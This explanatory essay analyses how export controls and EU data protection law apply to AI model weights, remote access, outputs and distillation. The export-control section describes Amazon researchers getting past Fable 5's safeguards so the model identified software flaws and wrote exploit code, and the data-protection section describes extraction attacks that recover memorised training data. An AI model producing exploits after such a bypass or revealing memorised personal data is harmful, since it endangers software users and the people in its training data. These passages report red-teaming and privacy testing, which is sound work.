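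The argument against control starts with the narrow scope of the lists. They generally cover only the information specifically responsible for reaching a controlled level of performance, such as the exact heat treatment that keeps a turbine blade from failing. A general-purpose model probably can't supply that information if it was trained on one manual, once, among trillions of tokens. Web data is also likely to include some controlled documents posted without permission, so if a single document were enough to make a model controlled, nearly every large model would be.

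The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote an explicit rule, with its own conditions, for controlling a model based on the chips or teacher model used to train it. It has written no similar rule for technical data, which suggests that training on controlled data doesn't automatically make a model controlled.

Both arguments are good, but they apply to different models. The case for control is strong when a company has fine-tuned a model repeatedly on a small set of controlled documents, and weak for a general model that may have seen a few. For models in between, it makes sense to test what the receiver could learn. The test would have to compare the model's answers to technical questions with those it gave before fine-tuning. Searching for copied passages would not be enough, because export law protects the information, however it is worded. If both versions give the right heat treatment,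 the model probably learned it from public sources, and published information is not controlled. If only the fine-tuned version does, the weights contain information that the company could not have sent as a manual.

A company that finds this should probably treat the weights as it treats the manuals, even inside its own offices, because letting a foreign engineer in California use the model could be a deemed export. A clean test result is less conclusive, since better questions might still bring the information out.

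### Control lists in Europe and China

The European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, as revised in 2025, covers quantum computers and some chip-making equipment but has no entry for model weights. The British list is similar. Authorities in the EU and Britain can still require a licence for unlisted items, which could include a weight file, if they are intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

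China's catalogue of restricted technologies doesn't list weights either. It includes technology for personalised recommendations and for some AI interfaces, such as speech recognition, and the government could try to apply those entries to parts of a model. Chinese companies have nevertheless published the weights of many of their best models.

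## When access and outputs count as an export

Most foreign users of American models send text to a server in the United States and get an answer back, without receiving any weights. Until June 2026, the industry relied on older government advice that such remote use was not an export.

### The older position on remote use

The advice came in three letters to companies that had asked how the rules applied to them. The first, from January 2009, was about cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that supplying computing power is a service that the regulations do not cover, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore does not have to ask customers their nationality.

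In its January 2011 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that a cloud company needs no deemed export licence for foreign administrators who maintain its systems, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Cloud Computing* (2013). The third letter, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covered customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS again found no export of software, even when the program was restricted encryption software and the user was a foreign government. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

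These opinions only partly fit AI models. In the 2009 case, customers supplied their own data and the provider could not see what they were running, but a model's answer can contain information the customer never had. The reservation in the 2014 letter allows for this possibility, since a customer who receives no software could still receive instructions for making a controlled item.

### Eighteen days in June

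On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work. A week earlier, the White House had set up a voluntary scheme that let developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes in *License to model* (2026) that the order creating the scheme expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

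Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein reports an account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI adviser. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

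On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered both models, every country and every foreign person, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing them, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

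In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests during a dispute over its own product, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could repeat them.

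Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

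He lifted the whole requirement on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security weaknesses itself, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

### The two legal grounds and the objections to them

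Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS send a letter requiring a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

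Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive he feared that the company's models might be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported skill at cyberattacks gave this fear some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter applied equally to a programmer in Canada and a spy in Russia.

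The provision on emerging technologies has a different difficulty, which is that Congress attached a consultation and public notice process to it. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked what evidence he had and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

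Both grounds also require a controlled item and an export of it. Mayer Brown doubts that the department identified an item. To meet the definition of technology, the models would have to be required for making or using some item, and the letter did not name one. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and can hardly have referred to AI.

Whether there was an export depends on where the user is. For a customer in Canada, the department would have to show that the model left the United States, although its weights stayed on the provider's servers. For a Canadian in California, it would have to show a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable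 sees its answers but not the weights or the program.

The department's likely reply, according to the essay, is that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a customer who asks enough questions can train a copy. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, with difficulty, yet showing the compiled program to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. This comparison helps less with customers abroad, since sending them a compiled program is an export. A better answer is that distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities and takes deliberate work, which a lawyer in Toronto is not doing when using Fable to draft a contract.

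The case for the order was stronger for Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may handle the weights directly. Rozenshtein calls the weights the clearest fit for export control, but points out that such a control could deny model access to the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, and it described the harm to its business as "existential". It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court did not rule on whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said other companies building on American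 AI still faced the same threat, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports.

### A control on using a capability

The way the dispute ended shows that Lutnick's restriction was aimed at people using Fable to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts. Anthropic described no change to Fable's own weights, yet the department withdrew the licence requirement once the classifier had made such use harder. A better filter would not have helped if the department had been worried about someone obtaining the weight file.

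Mayer Brown similarly suggests that BIS was trying to control dangerous outputs rather than claim authority over AI models in general. On a broader reading, any American company that sells AI services to foreigners, or employs foreigners to maintain them, might need a licence.

Remote access suits this kind of control because the provider can change what customers are able to do. A letter could not have had the same effect on a model whose weights were already public. But sorting users by nationality was crude, and in practice it cut off Americans too. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect citizenship data. Such data could make a future order more selective, but collecting it would reduce privacy somewhat, and a determined attacker could still use someone else's account.

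The order also covered only one company's models. If Anthropic's tests were right, foreigners could get the same help elsewhere during the shutdown, including from a Chinese model that the US government could not switch off. A restriction on Fable would have been more useful if the bypass had exposed abilities that only Fable or Mythos had.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging such bypasses. The draft scale measures how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the method. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A scale like this could make decisions more consistent, but only if someone other than the developer can check the scores.

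The government has also influenced releases by request. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of approved organisations, and OpenAI agreed. A voluntary agreement avoids the question of whether access is an export, but it leaves the company's customers little to challenge in court. Mayer Brown instead proposes a published control, using a category BIS keeps for newly identified technologies, so that developers would know in advance which abilities require a licence. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access deals with chips and servers.

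### Whether an answer is controlled technology

A model's answer leaves the United States when a foreign customer receives it. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled, because the definition of technology covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. On this theory, nobody has to prove that the model itself left the country.

Suppose a customer in India asks a model how to keep a turbine blade from failing, and the model gives an unpublished heat treatment that the control list covers. An engineer who emailed the same instructions would need a licence if the list requires one for India. There seems to be little reason to treat the model's answer differently, since the regulations define technology by the information itself, not by who wrote it. But if the treatment is in a published textbook, neither the engineer nor the model's provider needs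 a licence.

It would be harder to say who exported the answer. In the 2009 opinion, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data that a customer produces with its service. The customer benefits from sending the data abroad, but BIS added that a customer outside the United States can't be the exporter either. If the same reasoning applied to AI, an answer sent to India might have no exporter. BIS would probably reject that result, because a model provider supplies the information as well as the computing power.

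The theory only weakly supports the June order, as the Harvard essay argues. Lutnick named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone make. Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with controlled items. To justify blocking all of them, the department would have had to show that Anthropic could not reliably filter out the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

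An answer can be useful for training a student model without containing controlled technical information. DeepSeek's published example, the problem in which *S<sub>n</sub>* is a whole number only when *n* is 12, teaches a student model to recheck its work and factor a difference of squares, but neither the answer nor the reasoning contains any such information. The table applies the ordinary rules to several things a foreign customer might receive, though BIS and the courts have not tested most of these cases yet.

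| What the customer receives | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| An unpublished manufacturing step on the control list | Controlled, as it would be in an email |
| The same step, available in a public textbook | Not controlled |
| An ordinary computer program written by the model | Usually free to leave, except to embargoed countries, blacklisted companies or for forbidden uses |
| One worked solution to a mathematics problem | Not controlled |
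| 800,000 worked solutions | Probably not controlled |

The set of solutions in the last row would not be technology for a listed item, because the control list has had no entry for model weights since November 2026. Even the repealed control on weights counted synthetic data only when classifying the student model, and did not make the dataset a controlled item. This row is still the most open to argument, because a large enough set can train a capable model, and someone could claim that the set is information for developing that model, and therefore technology.

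The word "required" is a further obstacle, because one set of good solutions can often replace another. Muennighoff and colleagues used answers from Gemini, while DeepSeek used answers from R1, so it would be difficult to show that any particular set was required to train a student model.

A rule aimed at datasets also could not easily separate harmful from harmless teaching. Worked solutions in mathematics may improve a model's reasoning on many subjects, including some that worry governments. Requiring a licence for every dataset that could do this would cover much ordinary research and education. It would make more sense to control datasets that teach a specific dangerous skill, such as writing working cyberattacks, and to test for that skill by training a student model on them.

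Existing law offers one way to act against dangerous use without calling it an export. According to the 2009 opinion, Americans may need a licence for a service that they know will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the service will help. An AI company that learned a customer was using its service this way could break the law by continuing to serve them, even if no answer contained controlled technology. The rule does nothing about customers who hide their purpose, and it doesn't cover distillation for ordinary commercial use.

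### Contracts and laws against distillation

For now, the main legal restriction on distillation is the provider's contract. A provider can enforce it quickly by suspending an account, without proving anything to a court or a government. The contract can also forbid training on answers that no export rule would control. But the provider has to notice the distillation, which is hard when a company spreads its requests over thousands of accounts. Someone who later receives a dataset of those answers may never have agreed to the contract, and suing a company in China is slow and uncertain.

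The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreign remote access to items covered by the export regulations. Supporters can point to the June dispute, in which the department used a power it may not have had. With clear authority, BIS could write a public rule that specifies which models and customers it covers. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't reach remote access. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, since legislatures sometimes confirm powers an agency already has.

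The bill would be less effective against distillation than against open foreign use. A company willing to use false accounts is unlikely to apply for a licence, so most of the paperwork would fall on honest customers. BIS would also have to decide which models to control, because the bill does not. The bill would most clearly help against proxy services that resell access, because BIS could require licences from companies whose reselling is currently only a breach of contract.

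House bill 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, would punish distillation after it happens. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would give the State and Commerce Departments and other agencies 180 days to identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" or sell fraudulent access to accounts. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283* describes a public list where an organisation could stay for up to five years.

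The government could then impose financial sanctions on the organisations or add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign companies. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill because it thinks Chinese companies use distillation to get round the limits on chip exports. These penalties would affect only the companies responsible, not other foreign customers. They could also deter large companies, which have more to lose from sanctions than from a closed account.

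An Entity List entry would not necessarily stop a company from using an American model, though. Listing restricts exports to the company, so if remote access is not an export, the company could still buy access unless the provider refused. The entry would cut the company off from chips and other American goods. That could be a heavy penalty, but it would not recover the answers or remove what a student model had learned from them. The two House bills therefore complement each other, since the Remote Access Security Act could make the Entity List apply to remote access as well. On the day it approved Huizenga's bill, the committee also approved one to speed up Entity List decisions, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

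The larger weakness of Huizenga's bill is the evidence it would depend on. American companies hold most of the records and compete with the companies they accuse. The September advisory by three US agencies listed several models that came out after DeepSeek supposedly used them. An error of that kind matters much more when it can put a company under sanctions. Publishing the dates, accounts and reasons for each listing would help, as would letting the accused company reply.

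A version of the bill that Huizenga offered as an amendment in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) tries to protect legitimate distillation by treating training that follows the provider's terms as "fundamentally distinct" from an attack. This lets companies license their outputs to one another, but if two companies trained on identical answers, only the one without permission would risk sanctions. A provider with very broad terms could turn minor breaches into a matter for the US government, so the law would need its own threshold for harm or scale.

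The White House has so far emphasized accusation and cooperation more. Its June order set up voluntary reviews focused on cyberattacks, and in July its science adviser publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Accusations are quick and easy to make, and they help other providers know what to look for. But without published evidence, they give Chinese companies little reason to change and outsiders no way to judge who is right.

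China could retaliate against tougher measures, and its officials defended distillation in their July talks with the Commerce Department. It could add model weights to its catalogue of restricted technologies, which would affect American researchers who build on Chinese open-weight models, as Muennighoff and colleagues did. But China could not take back the files those researchers already have, and Chinese companies would lose some of the foreign users they gained by publishing their models.

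## When data protection authorities treat weights as personal data

Data protection law restricts the movement of information about people, whereas export controls restrict a model because of what people could do with it. A weight file therefore falls under data protection law only if it contains information about people. European authorities have published conflicting answers since 2023 about whether weight files do.

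### Personal data, anonymity and transfers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information can be public or even false, so a false claim that a named man went to prison is personal data about him. It also doesn't have to include a name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the heads of the national authorities, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. That description identifies the person, because an observer can pick them out and treat them differently from everyone else.

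Information is anonymous if the means anyone is reasonably likely to use would not identify the people it came from. Whether someone is reasonably likely to use a method depends partly on its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a company could send an anonymous model anywhere without meeting its conditions. If the weights contain personal data, the company needs a legal basis for sharing them at all. It also has to meet one of these conditions before sending them outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway):

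| Condition | How it works |
|---|---|
| Adequacy decision | The European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data well enough. Britain, Japan and South Korea qualify, and so do American companies that join a certification scheme |
| Safeguards | The sender and receiver usually sign the Commission's standard clauses, and the sender checks that local law lets the receiver keep to them |
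| Exceptions | Narrow cases, such as the explicit consent of the people concerned |

Whatever the status of the finished weights, the GDPR applies to the training if the training data included personal data.

### Hamburg's argument about tokens

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the most permissive position in July 2024. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argues that language models store no personal data. In its example, the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") reaches the model as tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is about anyone. Training makes "ller" a more likely continuation of "Mü" than "he", which would give *Mühe* ("effort"), but Hamburg treats this as a fact about the German language rather than about Mia Müller.

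The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority points out that each of these refers to a particular person or to something that person owns, and argues that tokens and weights refer to nobody. On this view, it doesn't matter how easily someone could extract a record, because the weights don't relate to a person.

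The Hamburg authority therefore concludes that storing a model is not processing of personal data. Mia Müller can ask a company to correct or erase what its chatbot writes about her, but she has no such rights over the weights. A company that uses a model is not responsible if the developer trained it unlawfully. Hamburg doesn't discuss exports, but its position implies that sending a weight file abroad would not be a transfer of personal data.

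HmbBfDI notes that Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in October 2023. The Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which is produced by processing personal data but contains only totals and general conclusions.

Hamburg's description of tokens is accurate, but its conclusion doesn't follow. A single digit of a phone number is even less informative than "Mü". Suppose that, after a person's name, a model gives each correct digit of their ten-digit number a probability of 90%. It will write the whole number correctly about 35% of the time, compared with one time in ten billion by guessing. Such a model's weights contain information about that person, even though no single token does.

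Extraction results support this. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel but almost nothing from books published after its training, a difference that general patterns in English can't explain.

Hamburg also observes that nobody can recover the full training data from a model and that no key would decrypt it. This is true, since the file is far too small, but the GDPR protects each person separately, so one recoverable medical record is enough to affect the patient. The Danish comparison has a similar weakness, because totals can reveal individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 together, while another report gives €480,000 for a team that includes five of them. Subtraction shows that the sixth earns €70,000.

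### Is extraction too much effort?

Hamburg's fallback argument is that extracting training data from a model usually takes a deliberate attack, which requires skill, time and money. The attacker also needs the original data to confirm that the output isn't fabricated. HmbBfDI mentions an attack by Nasr and colleagues that cost only $200 in queries, but objects that this figure excludes the researchers' work and the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It adds that bypassing a developer's protections might be a crime in Germany, and that the CJEU doesn't count illegal means of identification.

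This argument has weakened as extraction has become easier. Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a bestseller from a commercial service for a few dollars. A bestseller is much easier to extract than a private letter, but Hayes and colleagues could also extract some of the emails in a model's training data. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identifying people. The point about crime applies mainly to remote access, because someone who runs a downloaded weight file has no provider's filters to get past.

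A better objection is that users may not be able to tell which answers are correct. A model might give one person's real phone number and invent numbers for 99 others. The EDPB's draft guidelines describe a similar case, in which someone infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation but gets only one right with much confidence, and cannot tell which. The EDPB doesn't count this as identification. But anyone can check a phone number by calling it, and a person with the weights can compare the probability the model assigns to it with the probabilities of other numbers. A model's mistakes may therefore protect some people in its training data without making the whole model anonymous.

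Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reject the Hamburg and Danish positions. They compare weights to an MP3 or PDF file, which is personal data if it allows someone to identify a person, even though nobody can read the raw file. They argue that if people can retrieve personal data from a model, uploading, downloading or sharing the model counts as processing that data. This seems the better reading of the definition of personal data, though it makes each model's status depend on what people can extract from it.

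### The EDPB's two likelihoods

Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It wrote that training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data from their training, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant:

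- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone obtains such data through queries, whether or not they meant to

A filter that blocks phone numbers in a chatbot's answers reduces the second likelihood, but does not reduce the first if the weights are exported without the filter.

Both likelihoods have to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. The EDPB doesn't give a percentage that counts as insignificant, but it tells authorities to consider people who were never meant to have the model, such as someone who obtains a leaked copy. A model that anyone can download may need to withstand stronger attacks than one that only a few employees can use.

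Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test. The developer also has to document what it did, including how it chose and filtered the training data, who tested the model and how, and the ratio of training data to weights. If the documentation doesn't show that the developer's measures worked, an authority can find that it has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a real person's record from the model.

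The opinion is addressed to national authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it, but a court could still disagree with it. Hamburg's paper came out five months earlier. Its general rule that models store no personal data directly conflicts with the opinion.

### France's warning signs and attack tests

France's data protection authority has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure in the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A developer starts by looking for signs that the model may have memorised personal data:

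- **In the training data:** names, photographs or exact birth dates, rare records, and duplicates.
- **In the training:** many weights for the amount of data, a model that fits its training data too closely, no differential privacy, and fine-tuning on personal data.
- **In the model's use:** generating content that resembles the training data, or published attacks on similar models.

The signs about model size and duplicates match the experimental findings on memorisation. One sign can be enough to require testing, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is anonymous. In most cases the developer has to attack its own model, and CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. CNIL includes a large language model trained on unmodified internet text among its examples of models that need testing.

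In another example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports in which the patients' names have been replaced. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as exposed, or it can try stronger attacks to see whether they are better protected. The extra work may be worthwhile, because confidential records require much stronger safeguards than text that was already online.

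If a model fails the test, its owner can still try to build an anonymous service around it. Users must have no realistic way of reaching or recovering the model, and attack tests on the complete service must show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant. The GDPR might then not apply to using the service, though it would still apply to the weights. A European company could therefore offer foreign customers remote access without sending them personal data from the training set, but it would have to meet the transfer rules if it sent them the model as a file.

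New attacks can also change whether a model counts as anonymous. If someone extracts personal data from a model that its developer believed to be anonymous, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours. The developer is not necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the attack. CNIL can require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model, but this would do little about copies already on other people's computers.

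### Germany's consultation

When Germany's federal data protection authority, BfDI, asked for evidence in July 2025, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025). Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), who work for BfDI, presented the results from 30 responses in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. One-sixth argued that language models are never anonymous, one-sixth that they always are, and two-thirds that it depends on the model and its use. Bortnikov and Gosten noted that the claim that language models are always anonymous contradicts the EDPB's opinion.

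Respondents also disagreed about the risk of extraction. In the published breakdown, 37% called the risk real or high, 27% called it low, and 9% said that extracted text is not personal data, because the model generates it anew. Some of those who saw little risk said models reveal information only about public figures. These percentages are a poor guide to the actual risk, since the sample was small and more than half of the responses came from businesses.

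In one response, the German digital policy association D64 (2025) argued that providers can't convincingly show that people are unidentifiable, so the law should treat their models as processing personal data. This goes further than CNIL, which accepts that a developer can show that a model is anonymous.

Removing one person's data from a model's weights is not yet reliable, and retraining the whole model is expensive. If a person asks a company to erase their data, 76% of respondents would act on the system around the model, mostly by filtering its answers. But a company that sends only the weights abroad leaves its filters behind, and the receiver may not install new ones.

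BfDI does not appear to have issued a general ruling on weights since the consultation. The law firm Loschelder (2026) reports that BfDI's guidance for federal bodies recommends smaller language models where possible, to reduce the risk of memorisation. Meanwhile, the conference of German data protection authorities (DSK) has suggested new legislation. It lists the processing of data memorised in AI models among the areas that new rules could cover, which would make little sense if models never contained personal data.

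### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

The same data can be personal for the organisation that sends it and anonymous for the one that receives it. The CJEU confirmed this in September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation. It then sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code, and only the SRB could match the codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share the comments with Deloitte.

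The CJEU's summary, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), sets out three findings. The comments expressed personal opinions, so they related to the people who wrote them. Replacing names with codes could make the comments anonymous for a receiver with no realistic way of identifying the writers. But the SRB still had to inform the writers of who would receive their comments, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and so depends on whether the data is personal for that organisation.

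A developer that keeps its training data is in a similar position to the SRB because it can check whether a model's answer matches a real record, while a company that receives only the weights can't. The comparison is imperfect because Deloitte's copies had codes in place of names, whereas a model may reproduce a name together with the rest of the record. The receiver could then identify the person without a list matching codes to names.

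In its draft guidelines, the EDPB explains how to apply the judgment. A company that receives data for its own purposes normally judges anonymity by whether it could identify people itself, including by hiring an expert. A company that only processes data on another company's instructions has to judge anonymity from that company's perspective. Legal bans on identifying people can count, unless there is good evidence that those bound by them will ignore them. A promise in a contract is not a legal ban and can only supplement technical protection.

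The guidelines are strict about onward sharing. Suppose company A sends a file to company B, which can't identify anyone in it but is reasonably likely to pass it to company C. If A and B cannot rule out that C has realistic means of identifying someone, the file is personal data for C, for the transfer from B to C, and also for B. This makes it hard to treat freely shared weights as anonymous, even for people who lack the skill to attack them.

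The European Commission has proposed the opposite rule in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the wording given in the National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not become personal for B merely because a later receiver could identify someone. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected in February 2026 that this would narrow the definition of personal data further than the court had. The article, from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that the two bodies read the judgment too broadly, but accepts that this part of the proposal is unclear. The proposal would make it easier to send weights to a single company, but would not help if the receiver could extract the data itself.

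### An example from Lyon

Suppose a company in Lyon fine-tunes an open-weight model on 200,000 customer emails and wants to send the model to a company in India, which has no adequacy decision. It first tests the model by giving it the first 50 tokens of each email. For 40 of the emails, the model reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly, including names and details of complaints. The same test on newer emails outside the training data produces no matches.

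Only 0.02% of the emails failed the test, but the likelihood of extraction is not insignificant for the 40 customers who wrote them. The company in Lyon therefore cannot treat the model as anonymous under the EDPB's standard. It could send the weights without further checks under Hamburg's standard, because they would not contain personal data.

The company could delete those 40 emails, repeat the fine-tuning and test again. This might work well, as a similar removal did in Borkar and colleagues' distillation experiment. But the company would still have to try other attacks and look for personal data that the original open-weight model had already memorised. The rest of the example assumes that the company sends the model as it is.

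### Sending the weights to one partner

If the Indian partner will use the model for its own business, the company in Lyon first needs to find out what the partner could extract. The partner doesn't have the emails, so it can't copy their opening lines into a prompt. But many emails begin the same way, and it could try common greetings followed by common names. The contract may forbid this, but the EDPB would not consider that enough, so the company would need to run the attacks that someone with the weights but not the emails could carry out.

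If those attacks succeed, the weights are personal data for both companies, and sending them is a regulated transfer. The companies can sign the standard clauses, which require the partner to keep the data secure, limit onward sharing, and delete or return it when the contract ends. These requirements fit a weight file fairly well.

Correcting or erasing one customer's data is harder. Bortnikov and Gosten note that the way a model represents data prevents precise changes to the weights. Lyon could retrain the model without that customer's emails, send the new version, and require the partner to delete the old one. No authority appears to have ruled on whether this would be enough, or whether the partner could rely on a filter instead.

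If the attacks fail, the weights might be anonymous for the partner but still personal data for the company in Lyon. The SRB judgment suggests that the company must still tell its customers that the partner will receive the weights, but it doesn't settle whether the transfer rules also apply. One argument against applying them is that they exist to protect people after their data leaves Europe, and a recipient that can't identify anyone poses little danger. One argument for applying them is that the sender can still identify the customers, and a better attack or a leak in India could make the weights personal data there too. Until an authority or court decides, signing the standard clauses is the safer choice.

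If the partner only runs the model on Lyon's instructions, Lyon's perspective determines whether the weights are personal data for both companies. The weights are personal data from that perspective, so the transfer rules apply.

### Publishing the weights

If the company publishes the weights instead, it has to consider anyone who might download them. The EDPB lists journalists, colleagues, neighbours, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies among the people who may be relevant. Some of them might already know how an email begins. For example, a customer's colleague who received a copy could test the model with the email's first lines. A licence that forbids extraction is only a contract, and the company would struggle to enforce it against people it can't identify.

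The model would therefore fail the anonymity test. It is less clear how the transfer rules apply. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU held that a woman who put personal data on a web page had not transferred it outside the EU, even though people abroad could read it. The court was applying an older law and assumed that the hosting company was based in the EU. Many developers upload their weights to Hugging Face, an American company, and sending the file to a host in another country looks more like an ordinary transfer.

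No authority appears to have decided whether publishing weights counts as a transfer to every country where someone downloads them. If it does, standard contractual clauses are of little use, because the developer has no agreement with most of the people who download the weights.

The company should not publish this model even if publication does not count as a transfer. Publication is still processing of personal data, so the company would need a legal basis for making its customers' complaints available to everyone, and it is unlikely to find one. The uncertainty about transfers matters more for a model trained on public web pages. Its developer may have a better case for publication, but the training data includes far too many people to ask for consent.

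### Sending synthetic emails or a student model

The company could also keep the weights in Lyon and have the model write 100,000 synthetic emails for the partner to train on. These emails aren't anonymous just because they are synthetic. The EDPB includes synthetic data and AI models among the things from which someone might infer new information about a particular person. The company first has to search the emails for real names, phone numbers and long passages, then consider less obvious clues, such as the small changes in word choice that Meeus and colleagues detected.

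The EDPB suggests checking whether such a clue comes from a customer's data by having the company make two versions of the synthetic set, one from all the emails and one from a copy without that customer's emails. If someone can draw the same conclusion about the customer from both sets, the conclusion comes from general knowledge and doesn't count against anonymity. If they can draw it only from the first set, and it could affect the customer, that set fails this part of the test.

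Repeating this for every customer would be impractical, but differential privacy limits the same difference for all of them at once. A low enough limit for each customer would be strong evidence of anonymity, though it might make the synthetic emails much less useful.

Personal data is easier to remove from a synthetic dataset than from a weight file. If one artificial email contains a real customer's complaint, the whole set counts as personal data until the company deletes that email, which takes seconds. Removing a memorised email from the weights may require retraining. Once the set passes the test, the company can send it to India without standard clauses. The company still needs a legal basis for creating the set, because doing so involves processing the original emails.

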